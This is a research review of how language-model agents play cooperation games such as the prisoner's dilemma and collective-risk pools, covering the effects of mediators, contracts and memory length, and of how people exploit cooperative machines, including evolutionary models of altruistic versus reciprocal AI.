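*Reciprocity* is an agent's average chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated, minus its average chance after its partner defected. For tit-for-tat, this is (1 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 1. *Persistence* is the same difference calculated for the agent's own last move, which for tit-for-tat is (1 + 0)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0. An agent that always repeats its own last move has a reciprocity of 0 and a persistence of 1. An altruistic agent scores 0 on both because it always cooperates.

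| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Every model's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, though the difference was small for Claude. Four of the five models still reciprocated to some extent, but Qwen was slightly more likely to cooperate after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated.

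Some of this persistence may come from the instructions rather than from habit. Averaged over all conditions, Qwen cooperated in about 80 percent of its moves with the selfish line and 7 percent with the cooperative line. If it chose every move at random at those rates, ignoring the history, most cooperative moves would come from agents with the selfish line, which would probably cooperate again in the next round. Pooling both kinds of agent would then produce a persistence of about 0.54 without any habit. The same calculation gives only about 0.05 for Claude, which played more similarly under the two instructions. Claude's persistence is therefore better evidence of a real tendency to repeat itself, even though Qwen's is much larger.

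### Paying when there is no risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which contributing is sometimes certain to be useless. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

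The fair share is 20 units each, or 2 per round, and leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, which averages

40 × (1 − p)

Contributing nothing is worth 36 on average at p = 0.1, so the group is better off taking the risk. At p = 0.9 it is worth only 4, so the group is better off reaching the target. The two options are worth the same at p = 1/2. The game is still a dilemma at high risk, because a player who contributes less than the rest of its group keeps more, whether or not the group reaches the target.

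At p = 0, there is no catastrophe to prevent and the pool returns nothing. A contribution lowers the giver's payoff without helping anyone, so neither concern for the group nor a dislike of risk can justify it.

The researchers tested one inexpensive model from each of five companies. Six copies of the same model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 1:

| Model | Units given per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff over all risk levels |
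|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average was 25.5. Grok and Gemini both reached the target every time, but Grok's players kept a quarter as much as Gemini's because they continued contributing after the pool was full. Qwen's players gave 2 units each round until the last, when almost all of them gave nothing. Six players giving 2 units for nine rounds collect 108, so these groups missed a target that one more such round would have reached.

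Four of the five models paid at zero risk, and all except Grok gave about the same at every positive risk. GPT-5.6 Luna's contributions differed mainly between zero and positive risk. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups reached the target at a risk of p = 0.9, and none did at p = 0.1.

The original prompt did not include the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues told each agent that only its own final cash mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, while Grok still gave 36.7. But Claude and Gemini continued to give their full share at a risk of p = 0.1, and only Luna gave much less at low risk (7.7 units) than at high risk (20.1).

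Ignorance of the payoffs does not explain this for every model. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and Luna usually identified whether reaching the target or contributing nothing paid more, and their answers changed correctly with the risk, but their contributions in the game hardly changed. A very cautious player might give the same answers and still contribute at low risk, so the contributions at zero risk are stronger evidence of habit.

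### Scripted partners

Huynh and colleagues then placed one copy of each model in a group with five simple programs. Some groups of programs always gave nothing, so the target was out of reach. Others always gave 4, so the pool reached the target without the model's contribution. The best response in both cases was to give nothing.

A model could not know this at the start, and early contributions might have been a sensible way to learn about its partners. But the history soon settled the matter. If five partners give 4 each, the pool is full after five or six rounds. If they give nothing, even maximum contributions from everyone cannot reach the target after the sixth or seventh round. The table shows the average number of units each model gave before and after that point:

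| Model | Before, partners give 4 | After, partners give 4 | Before, partners give nothing | After, partners give nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 14.2 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 10.9 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 4.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 12.3 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 16.7 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Claude, Gemini and Luna nearly always stopped giving once their contributions could no longer make a difference. Qwen and Grok kept giving, and Qwen gave more to groups that gave nothing than to groups that gave the maximum. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of the later contributions.

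No model consistently chose the best response. Across 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played exactly optimally in only 186, and in all of these the optimal contribution was the fair share that most models gave anyway.

For every model except Grok, the type of partner still explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions across these games, while the level of risk explained at most 5 percent, even counting its interaction with partner type. If a player had always given the best response, risk would have explained half of the variation. Most of the models therefore had a habitual contribution that they adjusted to other players but hardly at all to the level of risk.

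### One late defection in a mixed group

Gemini almost always gave exactly 2 units per round, so groups of Gemini copies reached the target of 120, but with nothing to spare. When Qwen took one of the six places, it usually gave nothing in the last round, and the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok gave more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target without Qwen's last contribution.

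Some models also free rode on generous partners. When playing with five copies of Grok, Luna gave only 10.5 units, and it contributed less from the start. Claude and Gemini gave less than 20 units, mainly because they stopped contributing after Grok filled the pool early.

Huynh and colleagues used these payoffs to simulate populations in which agents copied models that earned more. With only six agents, all in one group, Qwen spread most because it gave less than its neighbours. This hurt everyone. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent when the researchers chose a model at random. With 30 agents forming many groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. This change appeared with as few as seven or eight agents. A model that makes its own group fail can still earn more than everyone else in that group, but not necessarily more than the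 members of groups that succeed.

### Models that stay compliant

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small open models in 30-round matches against the extortionate and generous strategies that Press and Dyson's work made possible. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, had ordinary instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. The other three were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

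On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The gap was 53 points for Qwen3-8B but only 2 for Olmo-3-7B. The instruction-tuned models cooperated almost equally with both kinds of partner. Jung and colleagues call this "passive compliance" and warn that it leaves a model open to exploitation.

The label fits Llama better than Gemma. Llama was 28 points more likely to cooperate after its partner exploited it than after both cooperated. Gemma was 14 points less likely to cooperate after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, which is a weak form of retaliation. Neither model was generous to everyone. In one-round games with a stranger whose reputation they could not see, the two instruction-tuned models cooperated only 20 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the reasoning models.

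Cooperating with an extortionate partner can be a sound choice, because it earns the most points in a long match. Cooperating also earns the most with a generous partner, so a perfect points-maximiser would cooperate equally with both and look passively compliant. Llama was probably not making that calculation, since it cooperated less with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The reasoning models retaliated and often ended up in mutual defection, which denied the extortioner its gains but earned both sides very little.

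Qwen3-8B's written reasoning shows that it sometimes defected because it calculated the expected payoff of the next round alone, for which defecting is always better. Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice in a single round might not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones then rose from 53 to 80 points, mostly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. The reminder did not widen the gap for an instruction-tuned model.

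### Changing partners, mediators and contracts

A designer who cannot rely on a model's habits can change the rules of the game instead. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with six models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, where two sellers gain by undercutting each other. They told every model to maximise its own points. In single rounds without any added mechanism, all the newer models nearly always defected. The contributions at zero risk, by contrast, came mainly from prompts that left the goal open.

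The researchers then tried four changes:

- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again, with a continuation probability of 0.8, and see the last three rounds.
- **Changing partners.** Each agent meets new partners every round and sees their recent moves. In an extended version, it also sees how their earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** An agent can let a mediator choose its move, according to a plan that everyone knows in advance.
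- **Contracts.** Agents can agree to pay one another depending on what they do.

In a donation game, an agent that cooperates gives up c = 1 so that its partner gains b = 3. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, but defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting directly earns 0. If the partner does not delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating therefore never earns less than defecting, and the agent does not have to risk a first favour as tit-for-tat does.

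A contract could require any agent that defects to pay its partner 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns −1 + 2 = 1, while mutual defection still earns 0 because the payments cancel out. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. The payment leaves the agents' total payoff unchanged, unlike costly punishment, but someone has to enforce the contract.

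In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which higher-earning models became more common:

| Rules | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Changing partners** | 0.32 | – |
| **Changing partners, extended records** | 0.23 | – |
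| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The chance of another round was the same whether agents changed partners or kept the same one, and in theory it was high enough to sustain cooperation in both cases. But the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, so an agent gained little by building a reputation. They also defected against 80 to 100 percent of partners that had just defected. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that when partners rotate, a few defectors can spoil everyone's interactions.

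The models sometimes mentioned reciprocity in their written reasoning when they had a regular partner, but not when partners changed. In 58 percent of their justifications with changing partners, they mentioned uncertainty about what the others would do. The models did slightly worse with extended records, which should have helped them tell a justified refusal from an unprovoked one, but the difference was well within the margin of uncertainty.

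Contracts outperformed mediation in the equal mix partly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. The gap disappeared as those models became less common. The agents had to write and vote on the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves, but one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

At first, some models gained more from contracts than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14 on average, more than it would have if everybody had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a problem that usually faded once the models that occasionally defected became rarer.

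Neither the mediator nor the contract required altruistic or reciprocal agents. The models had instructions to be selfish, and the mediator or contract set the condition for cooperation, which in tit-for-tat is normally part of the player's own strategy. Both mechanisms therefore protect a designer who doesn't know what strategy another company's model follows, provided both companies accept the same mediator or enforcer.

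### When remembering more does harm

In CoopEval, repetition worked about equally well whether agents saw two, three or four past rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer memories. Copies of seven open models played the same four kinds of game for up to 500 rounds and saw between 0 and 80 previous rounds. Each agent was told that there was a 99 percent chance of another round, which gave it a strong incentive to protect future cooperation.

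With no memory, most models defected. Two rounds of history were enough for many to cooperate, but longer histories often undid the gain:

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | With 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma** | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| **Llama-4-Scout, public goods** | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| **Gemma-3-12B, trust game** | 51.2% | 9.5% |

Liu and colleagues found this "memory curse" in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, cooperation stayed at or above 95 percent at every memory length. The exact count is uncertain because the paper classifies Mistral-7B in the prisoner's dilemma as stable in one passage and as cursed in another.

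When one agent defects and its partner retaliates, a long record keeps both moves in the prompt for the next 80 rounds, as evidence to each agent that the other cannot be trusted. The model begins to behave less like tit-for-tat, which responds only to the partner's last move, and more like grim trigger. Cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers replaced the visible history with an equally long record of invented cooperation, so the length of the prompt alone did not cause the decline.

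Models that kept cooperating also wrote more about future consequences. To test whether such reasoning helped, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of it from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. But 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Removing the written reasoning also often reduced the decline in cooperation, so more reasoning does not always help.

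The study also shows only the harms of a long memory. Every partner was a copy of the same model, so agents never faced a persistent exploiter they could have identified by remembering its past behaviour. A designer could shorten the record to help agents resume cooperating, but would have to test whether this also made it easier for exploiters to return.

### Changes of wording and units

All five models in Han and colleagues' experiment changed how often they cooperated when only the size of the penalties changed, even though multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change which move is better. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent, GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44 to 68 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37 to 45 percent. The models often moved in opposite directions, so averaging across all five hid much of the change.

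The effect of payoff size also varied with the language of the prompt. Within each model, it was about twice as large in some languages as in others, although the Arabic and Chinese prompts also described the goal differently. A figure such as Grok's 91 percent cooperation rate therefore applies only to the particular payoffs and prompts tested.

Huynh and colleagues checked their results against several changes of wording. Claude, Gemini and Luna gave close to 20 units on average under both rewordings, and also without a hint that players should divide the target equally. But Grok's contribution fell from 35.1 to 20.6 units with one rewording. Qwen's rose from 18.4 to 34.7 without the hint, and its groups began to reach the target. Grok's high contributions and Qwen's failure in the last round may therefore be due more to particular prompts than to the two models.

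The payments at zero risk are more robust, because four models also made them when the prompt used neutral words. Claude and Gemini largely stopped making them when the prompt stated a selfish goal, so the models seem to pay by default when the prompt doesn't give them a goal. A company could remove this behavior, deliberately or by accident, by adding one sentence to the prompt.

The evidence for reciprocity is weaker. Han and colleagues found positive reciprocity in four models after pooling results across many payoff sizes and languages, but they used only one game and related prompts. The memory effect appeared in several games and models, though only between copies of the same model. CoopEval's comparison does not depend on any one model's cooperation rate, and it covers four games with mixed groups of models. Its prompts shared a standard format, so different wording might narrow the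 differences between mechanisms, but it would have to change behaviour a great deal to close the gap between contracts (0.80) and changing partners (0.32 or less).

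## Human partners of altruistic and reciprocal machines

A program that exploits altruistic agents does so regardless of who owns them. People may be more selective, returning a favour from another person but not the same favour from a machine. If so, a strategy that works well between people could fail when a machine uses it.

### Expecting cooperation without returning it

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this in nine experiments with 1,975 people. Participants played a single game for money and knew whether their partner was another person or an AI agent. The agent copied how people had played the same game, so its behaviour gave participants no reason to treat it differently from a person.

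In the trust game, the first player can stop, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. The researchers also used a prisoner's dilemma and two related games. In chicken, both players get nothing if both defect, so it is better to cooperate with a defector than to defect as well. In the stag hunt, each player gets 100 points if both cooperate, but a defector gets 50 whatever the other player does.

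| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| **Trust, second player** | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| **Stag hunt** | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a person, but they often cooperated less with the AI. The difference was largest for second players in the trust game. They already knew that their partner had cooperated, so distrust of the machine cannot explain why so many of them took the 100 points instead of cooperating.

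At these rates, an AI that trusts an American partner earns about 24 points on average (34 percent of 70), less than the 30 it would get by stopping. A person who trusts another person earns about 53, more than they would get by stopping.

People treated the AI worse mainly when they could gain by doing so, so a wish to beat the machine does not explain the results either. In the stag hunt, a participant could finish ahead of a cooperative AI by giving up 50 points, but most people cooperated, and their rates of cooperation with AI and human partners did not differ significantly.

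The ninth experiment used a new game in which the partner's kindness was clear. The first player passed the decision to the second, who could take a safe payoff or pass the decision back. Passing it back could not earn the second player more than the safe payoff and could leave them with nothing. The first player then chose between $1 each and keeping $2 for themselves. When the kind partner was a person, 43 percent of first players chose to share, compared with 22 percent when it was an AI. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty if their partner was an AI. About 50 people in each condition reached this final choice.

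Karpus and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People may not mind unequal payoffs when a machine gets less. They may also think a machine does what its makers designed it to do, so its cooperation is not a sacrifice that deserves one in return. The experiments do not test these explanations against each other.

However, somebody usually bears a machine's losses. Four of the nine experiments repeated the trust game and chicken with new descriptions of the AI. Half of the 636 participants learned that the AI was earning money for the institution it represented. People still exploited it in the trust game. In chicken they cooperated more than before, which the researchers attribute partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic. People might exploit the AI less if they knew they were taking money from a particular person, who is a more sympathetic victim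 than an institution.

### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games in the earlier study.

| Cooperation rate | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
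|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, second player** | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

In Japan, an AI that trusts first earns about 39 points, more than it would by not trusting. Trusting breaks even when 43 percent of second players share.

In Japan, second players in the trust game cooperated 10 percentage points less with an AI than with a person. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, so the evidence is too weak to support the paper's claim that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. The paper has stronger evidence that the gap in cooperation between human and AI partners was smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game.

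Japanese participants who exploited a cooperative AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did so, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers had expected some exploitation in both countries and examined emotions only as an exploratory question, so guilt is a plausible explanation that still needs to be tested.

### Samaritan and Discriminatory machines

These experiments recorded single choices, but people also copy one another over time, so machines could affect how people behave even when no machine is involved. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) modelled this in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, using a population of people and machines who play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

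A Samaritan AI is altruistic and cooperates with everyone. A Discriminatory AI is reciprocal. Because there is no earlier round to respond to, it reads the other player's intention, then cooperates with people who are about to cooperate and defects against the rest. With b = 3 and c = 1, a person earns the following from meeting one machine:

| | Samaritan AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | 2 | 2 |
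| **Person defects** | 3 | 0 |

The people in the model start with a strategy and change it by imitation. At each step, one person compares their average payoff with that of another member of the population, who may be a person or a machine. The chance of copying the other's strategy is

P(copy) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)])

The constant β, the *intensity of selection*, measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. At β = 0, people copy half the time regardless of payoffs. At β = 0.8, they copy someone who earns 1 point more 69 percent of the time, and at β = 5, more than 99 percent of the time. Booker and colleagues call societies with low β "slow-moving" and those with high β "fast-moving". The effect of a given β depends on the payoff units, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β.

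Samaritans encourage cooperation by giving people an example to copy, but defectors get a higher payoff from them than cooperators do. Discriminatory machines reward cooperation, but they defect against defectors, who therefore see no cooperation to copy.

### Ten people and twelve machines

Suppose a group has ten people, five of whom cooperate, and 12 Samaritan machines. Cooperators average 1.29 points per meeting and defectors 2.43, a gap of 1.14. But a defector looking for someone to copy can find 17 cooperators (five people and 12 machines), while a cooperator can find only five defectors. At β = 0.1, the payoff gap hardly matters and cooperation spreads. At β = 1, the two effects nearly cancel out, and at β = 1.5 defection spreads.

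If the 12 machines are Discriminatory, cooperators still average 1.29, but defectors average only 0.71. Cooperators now average 0.57 more than defectors, and neither side has more examples than the other any longer.

Booker and colleagues assume that people occasionally try the other strategy at random, and that it then either spreads to everyone or disappears. They compare the chance that one cooperator converts a group of defectors with the chance that one defector converts a group of cooperators. In this example, the first chance divided by the second is

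Samaritan: r = 293,930 × exp(−10.29β)

Discriminatory: r = exp(5.14β)

The payoff gap is the same however many people cooperate, so each exponent is that gap summed over the nine possible mixed groups (9 × 1.143 = 10.29 and 9 × 0.571 = 5.14). The large number in the Samaritan formula is the advantage from having 12 permanent examples. People cooperate for a fraction r/(1 + r) of the time.

The two formulas give the same result when β = ln(293,930)/(10.29 + 5.14), or about 0.82. The last column of the table uses the paper's equation for a very large population with the same proportion of machines. Under that equation, the share of people who cooperate among Samaritans is 1.2/(exp(β) − 1), capped at 100 percent.

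| Intensity β | Samaritan, 10 people | Discriminatory, 10 people | Samaritan, large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | over 99.9% | 63% | 100% |
| **0.5** | 99.9% | 93% | 100% |
| **0.82** | 98.5% | 98.5% | 95% |
| **1** | 91% | 99.4% | 70% |
| **1.5** | 6% | over 99.9% | 34% |
| **2** | 0.03% | over 99.9% | 19% |

The choice of machine makes no difference at the crossover, because people cooperate almost all the time with either type. It matters most at the extremes, because discriminatory machines have little influence when people barely respond to payoffs, and Samaritans lose their influence when people respond strongly.

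The formula for ten people probably understates cooperation among Samaritans at high intensities. It assumes that a group of defectors changes only when somebody tries cooperation at random, although any of them could also copy a machine. The equation for large populations includes such copying, and it gives a more gradual decline in cooperation that also begins at about β = 0.8.

In a large population, Discriminatory machines make cooperation advantageous only if they make up more than c/b of the population, or one third in this example. Below that share, cooperation dies out at any intensity above zero. Samaritans still help at smaller shares. If they make up one fifth of the population, everyone eventually cooperates at β = 0.1, and about 15 percent of people do at β = 1.

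Booker and colleagues also simulated people and Samaritans on a grid and on a network with a few highly connected members, using b = 2. Samaritans again produced high cooperation at low intensity. At high intensity, they barely prevented complete defection on the network.

### People who ignore machines, and machines that misread people

The case for Samaritans depends almost entirely on people copying machines. If the ten people copied only one another, they would cooperate 26 percent of the time at β = 0.1 with 12 Samaritans, compared with 23 percent without machines. Discriminatory machines would still be just as effective, because nobody changes strategy by copying them.

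People who can recognise machines might also copy them for different reasons. Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues examined this with a version of the model in their 2024 paper, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*. They found more cooperation when people ignored the machines' earnings. This makes sense because Samaritans are generous but earn less than the people who exploit them, so someone who ignores earnings is more likely to copy them.

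Discriminatory machines, in turn, need to know what people are about to do. The model assumes that they always read intentions correctly. Suppose instead that they misread a share e of people, mistaking cooperators for defectors as often as the reverse. In the group of ten people and 12 machines, the advantage of cooperating then shrinks from 0.57 to

0.57 − 3.43e

Discriminatory machines stop encouraging cooperation when they misread one person in six. If they misread one in ten, they still encourage it, but they overtake Samaritans at about β = 1.02 instead of 0.82.

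Even a much more accurate machine would need evidence on which to base its predictions. Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, used 168,386 decisions to build a model of how people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They noted that cooperation varies considerably with the details of the experiment. A machine that meets a stranger once has no earlier moves by that person to learn from.

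The model also leaves out the losses to whoever owns the machines. A Samaritan loses 1 point every time it meets a defector, while a Discriminatory machine that correctly identifies defectors never does. An owner who pays for Samaritans therefore subsidises defectors in the hope that they will start cooperating.

### Fair offers in the ultimatum game

Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, applied the same comparison to the ultimatum game. Their simulated population had 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who never changed roles. Proposers offered either half of the money or a tenth. Lenient receivers accepted both offers, while strict ones refused anything below half. People could copy others in their own role, including machines.

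| Machine | What it does | Number needed for fairness at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Samaritan proposer** | Always offers half | Ineffective |
| **Samaritan receiver** | Refuses less than half | About 58 |
| **Discriminatory proposer** | Offers half to strict receivers and a tenth to lenient ones | About 8 |

The Samaritan receiver refuses low offers, which is costly punishment rather than altruism in the usual sense. The Discriminatory proposer offers each receiver the least that it will accept, as would a selfish proposer that knew every receiver's limit. The Discriminatory proposer promotes fairness only because lenient receivers earn less from it, which gives them a reason to become strict.

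Generous proposers give receivers no reason to be strict, because strict and lenient receivers earn the same when everyone offers half. Proposers can then go back to making low offers and keep nine tenths of the money.

The table gives averages over an extremely long time, which may mislead a designer who wants to change an unfair population. Suppose all the human proposers make low offers and all the human receivers accept them. With 58 strict machines added, a low offer still earns a proposer 0.57 on average, compared with 0.50 for a fair one. With eight Discriminatory machines instead, a lenient receiver earns 0.10 and a strict one 0.04. At β = 100, people nearly always copy whoever earns more, so neither group of machines would start a change. The payoffs begin to favour fairness with more than 80 strict receivers or more than 25 Discriminatory proposers. Fewer Discriminatory machines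 than strict ones are still needed, but the ratio is about three to one instead of seven to one.

At β = 0.1, a single strict machine was enough to make both human groups fair. Fairness prevailed almost completely in about 88 percent of the settings with Samaritans and about 50 percent of those with Discriminatory proposers. However, the Samaritan settings included up to 200 machines and the others only up to 100, so the higher percentage is not evidence that Samaritans are more reliable. The Discriminatory proposers also had perfect information about every receiver's limit.

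### Knowing that the partner is a machine

If people exploit machines because they are machines, a company could try to hide that its agent is one. Karpus and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which programs learned to draw people into cooperation over repeated games when people thought they were playing with another person, but cooperation collapsed once people knew they were playing with a program. The researchers also warn that widespread disguise could backfire, because people who suspect that any stranger might be a machine could start exploiting other people too.

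A more recent experiment suggests that a machine can win cooperation without hiding what it is. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 Chinese university students play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each student had a new partner in every round, and the two exchanged messages before choosing. The partners were either other students or GPT-4 agents with one of three personas:

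- **Cooperative** agents tried to maximise the two players' combined payoff. They cooperated almost every time, so they were altruistic in practice.
- **Fair** agents disliked unequal outcomes but gave slightly more weight to their own. They usually cooperated, but sometimes defected after agreeing to cooperate.
- **Selfish** agents cared only about their own payoff and usually defected.

Among students who knew what kind of partner they had, those paired with fair agents cooperated about as much as those paired with other students. Those paired with cooperative agents cooperated significantly less, by about half a standard deviation. Students also broke more of their promises to cooperative agents than to fair ones, although the cooperative agents always kept theirs.

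This fits the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found. A partner that always cooperates is safe to exploit because it is more predictable than one that may defect. But the experiment doesn't show that occasional broken promises make people cooperate. The personas also differed in what they wrote, and students rated the fair agents as more trustworthy and likable than human partners. Because partners changed every round, a student could not expect the same agent to retaliate later.

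The results also cast doubt on the idea that people will copy a Samaritan. After meeting a series of altruistic machines, students cooperated less than they did among people. Their cooperation was most strongly related to how much they thought other students were cooperating. People may therefore follow the example of other people, even when most of their partners are machines.

Wang and colleagues ran the same comparisons with students who were told only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and the main results did not change. This shows that fair agents did not need to conceal what they were. The experiment did not test agents presented as humans, though, because these students knew they might be playing with a machine.

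Other experiments have found more cooperation with reliable machines. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80 percent of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner kept its promises, whether the partner was a person or an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) also found high cooperation among 126 people who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a GPT-5.2 chatbot. Repeated play gives people a selfish reason to cooperate, which Karpus and colleagues removed by using single games. Those games therefore show how people treat a machine that cannot respond, but not how they would treat one they meet every day.

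### When machines reliably contribute

People in a group can exploit machines by doing less and letting the machines make up the difference, without defecting against any one machine.

*The art of compensation* describes an experiment with the kind of shared-pool game that Huynh and colleagues used to test language models, in which a group that misses its target risks a catastrophe. In the mixed groups, three of the six members were AI agents whose approach had succeeded in earlier groups. These groups avoided the catastrophe no more often than all-human groups, but the people in them earned more on average, apparently because they contributed less and kept the difference.

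At the stakes Huynh and colleagues used, each player's fair share was 20 of its 40 units. If the three machines contribute 30 each, the three people can reduce their contributions to 10 each and keep 30. The group still only just reaches the target, so the machines' extra contributions leave the people with more money but make nobody safer.

Contributing less is not always exploitation, because contributions beyond the target help nobody. However, the same paper cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, which found that people generally behaved more selfishly when some of the other players were artificial, and tried to exploit those players. It also cites an experiment in which people cheated machines more than they cheated other people, and preferred to play with machines for that reason.

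A reciprocal machine could respond by contributing less, which would protect its owner from paying for everyone else. But if the people do not make up the shortfall, the group misses the target and the owner is exposed to the catastrophe too.
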